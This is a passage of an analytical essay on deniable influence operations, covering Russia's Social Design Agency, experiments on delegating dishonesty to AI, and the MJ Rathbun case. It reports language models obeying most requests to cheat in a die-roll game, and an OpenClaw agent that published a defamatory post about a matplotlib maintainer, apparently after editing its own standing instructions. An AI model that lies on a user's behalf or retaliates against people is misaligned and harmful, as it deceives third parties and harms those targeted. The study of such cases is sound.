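The study also has limits that a larger sample would not fix. Exposure was not random, so the results are correlations. The data show which posts appeared in users' feeds but not which ones they read, and they depend on Twitter having identified the right accounts. The study does not cover Facebook, Instagram or the Russian hacking of Democratic emails. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which fed doubts about the legitimacy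 of the election result. Prigozhin's boast on the eve of the 2022 vote can be read as an attempt to get the same effect without having to persuade voters.

### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the political consultant Ilya Gambashidze founded in 2017, has since replaced Prigozhin as the Kremlin's best-known online contractor. It does similar work but has different owners and closer supervision. The Insider (2026) reports that Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in Russia's presidential administration, discussed a propaganda campaign in the West with Gambashidze in spring 2022. That summer the Kremlin decided to launch it in five European countries. Researchers call the campaign Doppelgänger because the agency built copies of well-known news sites and filled them with invented stories.

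Much of the evidence comes from hacks and leaks. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) draws on more than 3,000 of the agency's documents, and *Putin's “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) uses hacked correspondence between the agency and the presidential administration. According to the Council of the European Union, the administration finances and controls the campaigns, and Kiriyenko must approve major operations abroad. That evidence, if a court accepted it, would come much closer to showing control of particular operations than anything in Mueller's indictment did.

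The staff still had some freedom. In June 2024, one staff member was assigned to produce material on the Paris Olympics "for discrediting and planting." The assignment included a suggestion to make fake safety guides about terrorism and infections, but the staff member had to come up with the details. The Kremlin could probably deny knowing about a particular forgery even though it had commissioned the campaign.

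American, British and European authorities have repeatedly acted against the agency. The EU imposed sanctions in July 2023 and the United States in March 2024. American authorities then seized 32 internet domains in September 2024, as FinChannel reports, and Britain imposed sanctions the next month. On 16 November 2026 the EU listed 24 of the agency's employees by name, but that listing is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

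The earlier measures did not visibly reduce the agency's output. In 2026 it worked on campaigns in Armenia and Israel, according to The Insider, and Kremlin disinformation networks backed Viktor Orbán before Hungary's April election. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) describes people linked to the Kremlin's campaign as still active shortly before Israel's vote in October. Domain seizures did little damage partly because they left the staff, the text and the distribution accounts in place. DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026) describes a network in which websites hold the articles, and Telegram channels and automated accounts on X spread them.

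The agency's methods have changed, though. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reviewed 73 leaked files from May 2023 to April 2026. These include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks, meant to influence search results and AI chatbots' answers. Pressure on the cloned news sites may have encouraged this shift, or the agency may have followed its audience. The files are not enough to determine how much the agency achieved, since plans and progress reports written for a paying client tend to overstate the contractor's success.

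Lyndell describes one such report, a folder prepared for the presidential administration. It contained reposts of a false story, repeated by several Republican politicians, that Ukraine's president owned yachts. It also contained articles debunking the story, which apparently counted as evidence that the work had been noticed. Lyndell thinks the team has had more failures than successes, so the Kremlin may be overpaying for both deniability and propaganda.

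### Does deniability still pay?

The political scientist Justin Canfil argues in *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022) that using proxies in cyber conflict may no longer be worthwhile. A sponsor accepts the drawbacks of using a proxy to escape some of the blame. If investigators can usually trace the proxy, and victims are willing to blame the sponsor without proof that it gave an order, the sponsor accepts those drawbacks for little protection from blame.

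Survey evidence suggests that proxies still give sponsors some cover. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, by Scott Williamson, tested how Americans reacted to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. According to Sukin and Hedgecock's summary, respondents blamed a sponsor less when it used a proxy, but were no less willing to retaliate forcefully against the proxy than against a state. Williamson calls the reduction in blame modest. As with the cadets, the attacks were hypothetical, but even a small reduction in blame may be worth having when the proxy is as cheap as an office of writers.

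States may also hire contractors for reasons that have little to do with denial. Shekhovtsov (2025), in *The Kremlin's New Contractors*, compares Russia's use of private firms in political warfare with Western intelligence services' purchases of information, which add capacity without permanently increasing staff. If this convenience is the main attraction, it remains after the sponsor is exposed, which would explain why the Kremlin kept using the Social Design Agency after leaks had made its denials implausible.

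### Measures against sponsors and contractors

Publicly naming the sponsor is meant to counter its denial. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) argues that journalists using public databases and leaked records have made Russian denials much less believable and helped NATO members respond together. One exposure can lead to others, as when reporters noticed that Russian military intelligence had issued its officers consecutively numbered passports. But exposure can also make a government look more powerful, as Cormac and Aldrich warned, and de Buchet argues that Russia uses exposure to intimidate.

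*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* presents a formal model in which better detection can weaken deterrence. The model has several possible attackers and a defender who wants to punish only the guilty one. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others draw less suspicion and can attack more safely. If the defender starts detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute, it becomes less sure whom to punish and may hold back. Attribution therefore helps deterrence most when it identifies culprits, and a stream of reports about "suspected foreign accounts" may weaken it.

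Retaliation against a proxy does little harm to the state behind it, as Sukin and Hedgecock point out, so a victim has some reason to act against the state itself. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) assesses how Ukraine and its allies have tried to do this through sanctions, expulsions of diplomats and public statements. It deals mainly with hackers, so its findings apply only partly to propaganda firms. Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash see some value in sanctions as a signal and a personal inconvenience, although many of the people listed have few assets in the West. They found no public evidence that all these measures together had made Russia rely less on cyber proxies.

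A taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, was somewhat more hopeful. It found that sanctions can make operations slower, riskier and more expensive, especially when they hit hosting companies, technology suppliers and contractors with business abroad, according to Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”*. But it is hard for the EU to act quickly because all 27 members must agree to each listing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* also notes little evidence of major financial disruption.

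Arrests and takedowns work best against a proxy that depends on volunteers or business partners who can be frightened off. In 2024 police from more than ten countries seized the systems of LockBit, a criminal group that rented out extortion software. It came back online, but its partners no longer trusted it and its activity fell sharply, according to Chatham House. The United States secured the extradition of Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian accused of helping two pro-Russian hacking groups, which showed that people outside Russia could face trial for such work. But new groups have kept replacing the ones that police disrupt. A propaganda firm in Moscow is a harder target than LockBit because its staff can stay in Russia and its main customer is the state.

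The last approach, due diligence, does not depend on who gave the orders. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. Under this principle, Russia would have to take reasonable steps against a harmful operation on its soil even if Prigozhin had acted on his own initiative. Russia could not defend itself by denying that it gave instructions, but it might still do so by denying that it knew about the operation, since governments disagree on whether a state must actually have known or merely ought to have.

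According to Chatham House, most states that have published a position treat due diligence as binding in cyberspace, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept it as customary law. The victim of an influence operation would also have to show that the campaign itself was wrongful. Large-scale disinformation may amount to unlawful intervention in some circumstances, but no government has explicitly cited a breach of international law when publicly accusing another party of a cyber operation.

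Chatham House suggests borrowing from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on financial crime. A similar list of states that harbour cyber proxies could be useful where governments care about their reputation or need help to investigate. Ghana in 2020 would have been a plausible candidate for such help. Russia has long ignored the principle and would probably ignore the list.

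## Experiments on delegating wrongdoing to machines

The contras and the staff of the Internet Research Agency were people, who could refuse an order or talk about it afterwards. Replacing them with software could make it easier for principals to ask for something shameful, and could change how harshly other people judge the principals once the act comes to light. The historical cases cannot isolate either effect, so the best evidence comes from experiments that keep the task the same and vary who or what carries it out. Most of these experiments concern cheating or selfishness over small sums of money, and none involves harassment.

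### How instructions affect cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the principal, the person who delegates, in 13 experiments. They mainly used a standard test of honesty in which a participant privately watches a die roll and reports the number. Participants made ten reports and earned one US cent per pip, so honest reporting paid about 35 cents on average and always claiming a six paid 60. The sums are tiny, but cheating in this task predicts behaviour such as fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

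Some participants reported their own rolls. Others had a program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

- Explicit rules: they specified which number the program should report for each face of the die.
- Training data: they chose one of three sets of example reports, which were always accurate, sometimes inflated or always six.
- A goal: they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

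The 597 participants in the first study could not choose whether to delegate, but the 801 in the second could. About half of those 801 used the program, regardless of which form of instruction was available. The two studies gave very similar results.

| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
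| A program with explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A program with chosen training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A program with a chosen goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became less explicit. To cheat with rules, a participant had to tell the program to report, say, a six when the die showed a two. Participants could get the same effect by turning a dial towards profit, without spelling out the lie. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or of looking dishonest to others. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015), who study indirect speech in unethical requests, describe a similar mechanism. People want to think of themselves as moral, so they misbehave more readily when something obscures what they are doing. For example, they steal tokens worth $10 more readily than cash.

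When the researchers showed the three training sets to a separate group, the most common prediction of how each program would behave was correct. Most participants therefore probably knew roughly what they were asking for, and the interface spared them from saying it. Unlike in the earlier cases, the principals can also deny the instruction to themselves, thinking "I only asked for profit" well before anyone else questions them.

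Vagueness is only part of the explanation. Honesty had already dropped by about 20 points when participants wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Merely having something else do the reporting seems to make cheating easier. Participants may also have taken the dial partly as permission to cheat, because the experimenters themselves offered profit as an alternative to accuracy. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with differently worded labels, but those labels still presented profit as an acceptable setting.

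In another of their experiments, participants chose an intermediary, human or machine, after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest ones and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An operator who picks a language model because it rarely refuses makes a similar choice, and can truthfully deny having told it to do anything wrong.

### Requests in ordinary language

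Operators usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, so they can be as blunt or as vague as they like. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write such instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human intermediary and for a language model. By their own account, the writers asked for some cheating in about 25% of the instructions. This was close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. The writers did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from people.

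Outside raters read the same instructions and thought that 40% asked for cheating. Much of the disagreement was over partial cheating, which the raters found in 25% of the instructions and the writers in 10%. The difference roughly shows how often other people see a hint in a request that its author considers innocent. However, the raters may have been too suspicious, since a language model's classifications of the same instructions largely matched the writers'.

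The researchers then repeated the exercise with a game that resembles tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross as tax. On average, they wanted human intermediaries to declare 85.0% of the income and machines to declare 82.9%. The gap is statistically reliable but too small to suggest that people see delegating to software as wholly different from delegating to a person.

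People and machines differed much more in how often they complied than in the requests they received. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and offered them a bonus for complying. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that people obeyed 42% of fully dishonest requests, such as "please cheat for the maximum", while the language model GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In the tax game, the rates were 26% and 61%. The gap remained when people received the instructions written for machines and machines received those written for people. Two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed 98% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

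These models came out in 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The human figures are less dated. More than half of the people refused to cheat even though refusing cost them money, much as Edgar Chamorro had pages torn out of the CIA's manual. A principal who relies on people must find willing ones, and everyone who refuses is a potential witness. A compliant model removes both problems, although Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

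Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. The researchers tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and a flat ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the system prompt (the standing text that frames a model's work) or at the end of the user's instructions. The ban worked best, especially at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4 responded to warnings more readily than the three newer models, but the researchers could not establish why.

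That placement makes it hard to restrain a principal who wants the harm. An operator who runs an AI agent on a private machine writes the user's instructions, can usually write the system prompt too, and is unlikely to prohibit the harm in either. The restraint then has to come from the model's training or from a company that controls access to the model.

### Whether people seek out AI as cover

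People may cheat more through a machine without having chosen the machine for that purpose. Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* examined the choice to involve one. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, who had to accept whatever they gave. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% chose this option, although it made the experiment take much longer, and those who did gave significantly less money. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program did the same job, which helped to separate the effect of the AI's apparent agency from the effect of added distance between the players.

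Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, and those with more generous dispositions, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve it. So were people who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility. This suggests that the results weren't simply due to selfish people choosing to use ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that AI lets people act selfishly with less moral discomfort.

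Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, also found that people preferred delegating to AI, in two experiments with 5,639 participants. People could choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A for seven children, or they could delegate the choice. In the first experiment, 17% delegated when they could delegate to an AI, compared with 6.75% when they could delegate to another participant. In the second, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Making the donation real instead of hypothetical raised delegation to AI from 25.9% to 29.7% and lowered delegation to people from 20.7% to 15.9%.

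Hüholt and Szech suspect that people convince themselves to trust the AI when they want to avoid a decision. Participants who could hand a real decision to an AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical. The difference is small, and neither donation was wrongdoing. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, while only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility, so many of them may simply have wanted a good answer.

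Köbis has since worked with a colleague, Terrucha, on choices between self-interest and cooperation. Their participants kept full control by writing the rules or prompts, setting the goals or selecting the training data. Delegating still seemed to change what people chose, according to *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, an account of the work by the German research centre RC Trust.

Other results suggest that people do not carefully plan how to keep their cheating deniable. In the second die-roll study, contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants were no more willing to delegate when the interface offered a vaguer way to cheat. The evidence that people behave worse when they can delegate vaguely is therefore stronger than the evidence that they seek out vague ways to delegate.

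### Blame for acting through other people

Any protection that AI gives a principal has to be compared with the protection a human intermediary already provides. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) found that people can shift responsibility by delegating a decision, and that this can be a strong motive to delegate. Hüholt and Szech cite experiments by Coffman (2011) and by Hamman and colleagues (2010) as evidence of the same pattern, in which principals behave more selfishly through an intermediary and third parties punish them less.

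In an experiment by Oexl and Grossman (2013), selfish players were punished less when they acted through an intermediary, even one who could not have made the outcome fair. An intermediary who chose between two unfair outcomes was punished more than when the player chose directly, but not when the intermediary only triggered a random draw. A language model's choice lies somewhere between a decision and a random draw, and observers might treat it as either.

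This protection may disappear when people think carefully. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) found in *Dirty work, clean hands* that people judged indirect harm less negatively when conditions favoured intuition, but not when they favoured reflection. A court that spends weeks on a case may therefore be less lenient about indirect harm than someone reading a headline.

Using an intermediary can also increase punishment. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce an unfair division of money. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the news, apparently because of how spokespersons phrased it. An AI agent that writes in a pompous or spiteful tone could have the same effect for its operator.

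### Whether a machine gives more cover than a person

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles, then each chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's payment. The substitute was a person for some and, for others, an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The affected participant could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, depending on the choice and its outcome.

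Even after a failure, participants gave a small reward on average. In the machine group, they gave €1.30 to someone whose algorithm had failed and €0.85 to someone who had failed personally, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). In the human group, the corresponding amounts were €0.83 and €0.73, and the difference was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

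That comparison is weaker than it looks, because finding a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the groups differ. The extra leniency was about 44 cents with a machine and 10 cents with a person. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 27 cents for the gap of roughly 35 cents, so chance could easily have produced it. The failures were also honest mistakes in puzzles, and people may forgive those more readily than misconduct.

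A larger experiment found that advice from an AI reduced punishment for selfishness no more than advice from a human did. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, asked 633 Americans to judge real people who had either kept 100 points for themselves or kept 60 and given 40 to a charity. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the other person. On average they spent 5.41 points on selfish people who had received no advice. They spent less on those whom a human adviser (4.35 points) or an AI adviser (4.33) had encouraged to be selfish.

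The researchers planned the sample to detect a one-point difference, so they could easily have missed a very small effect but probably not a large one. The judges held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's. These people carried out the act themselves, so their excuse was weaker than "the machine did it". The judges were harshest, at about 6 points, on people who had ignored advice to be generous. By analogy, the public might judge an operator more harshly if their AI agent had objected to an attack than if it had gone along with it.

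Two further results count against the idea that delegating to a machine has a special advantage over delegating to a person. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an experiment about military harm, participants in the United States, Japan and Germany held a human–robot team about as responsible as an all-human one. Hüholt and Szech cite an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person.

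### Blaming the machine and the human together

People can blame a machine without excusing the humans responsible for it. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) gave 145 people descriptions of workplace and other accidents, changing only whether the equipment was called an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". The robot label raised blame for the equipment by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, but blame for the manager in charge of safety changed by only 0.03. In a later experiment, 282 people considered a scenario in which a military robot fired during a raid and a girl died. Participants blamed the robot more when it was more sophisticated, but they did not blame the commanding officer or the robot's operator significantly less.

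In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found more evidence that blame can be shifted. Across three studies with 628 participants, people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, however, more blame for one party meant less for the other. The humans and machines in these scenarios acted independently, whereas Dawtry and Callan's manager was responsible for the robot. If that explains the different results, an operator benefits from looking like a bystander rather than a supervisor.

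Giving an AI a personality may also shift some blame to it. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo asked 101 people about an AI that had shown violent videos to a small child. Some read that the AI was a plain algorithm, and others that it was "Tony", a fun-loving AI that played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. People who read about Tony assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the company. Each shift was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35 and d = −0.34) and only just reached significance on one-tailed tests.

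The method partly produced this result. Participants had to divide exactly 100% of the responsibility, so anything they added to the AI's share reduced someone else's. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party separately. Describing the AI as human-like again increased blame for the AI but did not significantly reduce blame for the company. Even Tony, the human-like AI, received less blame than the company that made him. An operator who gives an AI agent a name and a personality can therefore expect at most a modest reduction in blame.

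### What the user asked for

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes the experiment that most closely resembles a dispute over an AI agent's instructions. About 160 British and American participants each read one version of a story in which an AI steals money by hacking bank accounts. In one version the user asks it to make money by hacking, in another the user asks it only to make money, and in the last the AI itself decides to seek money as a route to power. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

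| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | How far the user could foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking | 87 | 47 | 81 |
| Money | 50 | 74 | 42 |
| Neither | 49 | 73 | 41 |

Participants blamed the user 37 points less when the instruction did not mention hacking. Removing the goal as well made almost no further difference, so participants treated a vague instruction much like no instruction. A vague instruction is therefore attractive to a principal who wants the harm, because it gives them some influence over the outcome with little more blame than if they had given no instruction.

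Adding other parties to the story further reduced the blame on the user. In a later version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that did the planning and a separate tool that did the hacking. Blame for a user who had asked only for money was then 28 instead of 50, but the change made little difference for a user who had ordered the hacking. The user's ratings also fell when the story included a developer who had skipped security tests. These comparisons are between separately recruited groups, so they are less secure than the figures in the table.

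The experiment cannot show that AI gives better cover than a human accomplice, because no version had one person giving a vague order to another. One result hints that a person might take more of the blame. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack, participants rated the person's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI in the same position. The user may benefit from giving a vague instruction, whether a person or an AI receives it.

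Participants also knew from the story what the user had asked for. In a real dispute, people often disagree about the operator's instructions. If blame rises in proportion to belief, an observer who sees an even chance that the user ordered the hacking would assign about 68, midway between 87 and 50. The denial would then reduce the user's blame by only half as much as it would if the observer fully believed it.

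### Applying the results to harassment

These experiments bear mainly on the denial of instruction. Carro and Lagnado's foreseeability ratings also bear on the denial of knowledge, because participants thought a user who had asked only for money was much less able to foresee the hacking. The experiments cannot test the denial of the link, because observers know from the start who the principal is. Testing the denial of control would require an outsider to take over the machine, which did not happen in any of the experiments. A principal who successfully denies the link never has to argue about blame, so the experiments may understate the value of an AI agent that is hard to trace.

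The stakes are also very different from those of harassment. A participant who always claims a six gains about 25 cents, which comes from researchers who expected to pay it. The tax game took money from a charity that participants strongly supported, and both people and GPT-4 obeyed a smaller share of fully dishonest requests in that game. Harm to a named person might reduce compliance further, though the two games also differ in other ways.

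Principals may not feel the same guilt either. People who harass someone are often angry with them or think they deserve it, so they may already feel innocent. Managers at the Internet Research Agency told their writers plainly whom to attack. Vague instructions would help principals like these mainly to avoid blame from others. The die-roll findings apply more naturally to people who would hesitate to write the abuse themselves but might accept it from a program they had told to get results.

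A vague goal is also more ambiguous outside the laboratory. Lying is the only way to raise profit in the die-roll task, so the dial setting shows a good deal about what the participant wants. An AI agent told to defend a project or win an argument can do so in many decent ways, so loosely worded instructions, like those behind the 2026 attack on the software maintainer, show much less about what the operator wanted.

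## The MJ Rathbun attack: deciding whether an agent acted alone

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an attack on his character. The agent's anonymous operator wrote, "I did not instruct it". Shambaugh gathered far more evidence than most targets of harassment could, but it does not settle whether a person ordered the attack.

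### The rejection, the attack and the apology

By early 2026, volunteers on open-source projects had to review a great deal of poor code written with AI. Matplotlib's maintainers therefore required a human to take responsibility for every contribution and show that they understood it, according to Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog. On 10 February, the AI agent submitted a small change through a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. According to the copy preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the new code ran 24% or 36% faster in tests, depending on the case.

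The task was labeled "Good first issue", which the project reserves for people learning how to contribute. According to Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh closed the submission with the explanation "Per your website you are an OpenClaw AI agent" and added that the task was for humans. The agent responded with a link to a blog post about him, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time (Willison, 2026).

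The post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. It used Shambaugh's past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy and claimed he had acted out of insecurity to protect "his little fiefdom". According to The Shamblog, the post presented invented details as fact and drew on personal information from elsewhere on the internet. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". Shambaugh described the attack as an influence operation against a "supply chain gatekeeper", meaning an attempt to get code into widely used software by damaging the reputation of the person who reviews it.

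The agent later apologised in the GitHub discussion and in another blog post, but continued submitting code to other projects. According to Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, the agent deleted the attack post, but Shambaugh says it stayed up after the apology.

Shambaugh published his account on 12 February. The news site Ars Technica covered it the next day, then withdrew the article because it contained fake quotations attributed to Shambaugh, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* reports. AI tools used by the reporter had generated the quotations.

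A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public activity from GitHub. The Shamblog describes 59 continuous hours of activity, at regular intervals day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. When The Decoder covered these findings in *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent was still active on GitHub and nobody had yet claimed it.

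### The operator's statement

The operator came forward about six days after the attack. In a statement that The Shamblog quotes at length, they called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. They had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see all of the agent's activity. They may have intended this, or may just have been trying out models.

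The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. They had also told it to set up scheduled reminders for "almost everything", including responding to comments, and to write a blog so they could follow its work without getting messages. The operator's messages were mostly a few words long, such as "respond how you want". When the agent told them someone had commented on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

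That last reply shows the agent had been bringing these comments to its operator, who could have read a draft or said no but instead told it to stop asking.

The operator said they did not know why the agent had posted the attack, had not told it to target Shambaugh, and had not read the post beforehand. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", almost certainly because a "not" is missing. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it "you should act more professional" and, by their own account, nothing else.

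They also shared the agent's main file of standing instructions, which OpenClaw calls its "soul" document. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down" and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It also told the agent not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, but that everything else was "fair game". It did not mention Shambaugh or retaliation. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because people usually need elaborate prompts to get a model past its safety training and the file contained none.

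The agent had published its own copy of the file in a post about its configuration. The two versions match, except that the agent's lacks the last several lines. The match is weak corroboration because the operator could publish on the same blog.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account was no longer active by the time he published the statement.

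### What the operator conceded and denied

The operator admitted running the agent and supported the claim by posting on its blog. But they stayed anonymous, so the admission did not identify anyone Shambaugh could sue or a journalist could question. In practice, anonymity protected the operator about as well as denying the link would have. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

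The operator's denial of knowledge covers only the period before publication. The agent then told them about the negative reaction, and they had set up the blog to see what it was doing. They left the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why. Even if they knew nothing that first night, they could have taken the post down or switched the agent off soon afterwards.

The operator's denial that they instructed the agent may well be true in the narrow sense that they never asked for an attack. They gave the agent a goal and a temperament and left the details to it, much as participants in the die-roll experiments could turn a dial towards profit without asking for a lie. The agent and the operator give different accounts of the later guidance. In a GitHub comment, the agent said it had been told after the incident to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens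 arguing". The operator mentioned only telling it to be more professional. Either the agent made up some of this guidance or the operator was more involved than they admitted. The agent also claimed in that comment to have deployed itself, so the comment is poor evidence on either point.

The operator never claimed that another person had steered the agent. They came closest to denying control when they said that they did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the soul document, and that the agent had spent time early on using Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their account suggests that the agent picked up its combativeness elsewhere and wrote it into its own instructions. But the free-speech line contains the misspelling "1st ammendment", which looks more like a person's typing than a language model's, so the operator may have written the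 line and forgotten it.

### Shambaugh's three explanations

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction, review or approval. He put them at 20% that the operator ordered the attack or saw it coming and approved it, and at 5% that there was no AI agent, only a person who wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it.

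The evidence against a human impostor is fairly strong. The agent researched Shambaugh and produced consecutive posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have by hand. The posts also read like machine prose, with many dashes, bold type and short leading questions. The operator's statement, by contrast, rambles and contains spelling mistakes. It uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in. A person could still have copied the agent's posts out of a chatbot, but keeping that up for 59 hours would have been tedious.

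Some observers were more sceptical before the operator came forward. 404 Media thought it was impossible to tell from public information whether the agent was acting by itself or was a person pretending to be an AI. Pixel Envy found it plausible that someone "desperate to make waves" had staged the whole affair, and thought a mix of generated text and human intervention would probably come to light. The operator's statement should not have reassured them much, because it came from the person they suspected.

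Most of this evidence cannot show whether the agent acted on its own or on a person's orders. An AI agent ordered to attack Shambaugh would have written just as fast, in the same style and through the same night. The 59 hours of activity show that software was doing the work, but the operator could have messaged it at any point. Shambaugh initially called the activity pattern good evidence of autonomy, but later acknowledged this gap.

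The remaining evidence is mostly about motive. In favour of autonomy, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which is odd behaviour for a troll's tool, and the operator had little reason to expect the post to become famous. The operator also came forward eventually, but waited six days, apologised half-heartedly and stayed anonymous. There was also enough excitement about OpenClaw that faking an autonomous attack might have seemed worthwhile. Évelyne, a reader of the blog, argued that the attack departed too far from the agent's usual tone, and suspected that a person had been role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally.

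Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency one or two hours after the story took off on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. This could have given the operator a financial motive. Shambaugh thinks it more likely that opportunists with no connection to the agent created the coin, and the timing fits that explanation at least as well.

Because the evidence is so ambiguous, the odds that the agent acted alone depend heavily on how often AI agents attack people unasked. Joseph and Malis's model would require this rate, but no good estimate of it exists. As late as November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was publicly asking whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment. He expected both unintentional and directed cases to become more common, and he linked to only one example, Shambaugh's (Matias, 2026).

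Shambaugh's 75% covers two versions of autonomy, and he didn't give separate odds for each. In one, the operator wrote the combative soul document more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of negligence. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file itself. OpenClaw's default file encourages such edits by describing the document as "yours to evolve", though it also instructs the agent to tell the user about any change. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote several lines and the agent added others, and that once the story had spread, the operator was too curious about the experiment to stop it.

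If Shambaugh had to prove in court that a person probably ordered or wrote the attack, he would lose on his own estimate of a 25% chance. He would do much better if he only had to prove that the operator had been careless.

### The records that could have settled it

Several records would have been more informative than apostrophes, but outsiders could see only one of them.

| Record | Who would hold it | What it could show |
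|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's session transcripts | The operator | The operator's messages before the attack, and each step the agent took |
| Earlier versions of the soul document | The operator, if they kept any | When each line appeared |
| Logs of calls to the language models | The model companies, for a limited time | The text that the model received just before it wrote the attack |
| Registration and login details | GitHub | Who opened the account |
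| Public activity on GitHub | Anyone | When the agent acted there |

The transcripts would have been the most direct evidence. Complete transcripts with no order to attack would have made the operator's denial hard to doubt. They would also have shown whether the agent had edited its own soul document. But the transcripts were on a machine the operator controlled, so an outsider would have needed a way to check that nobody had altered them.

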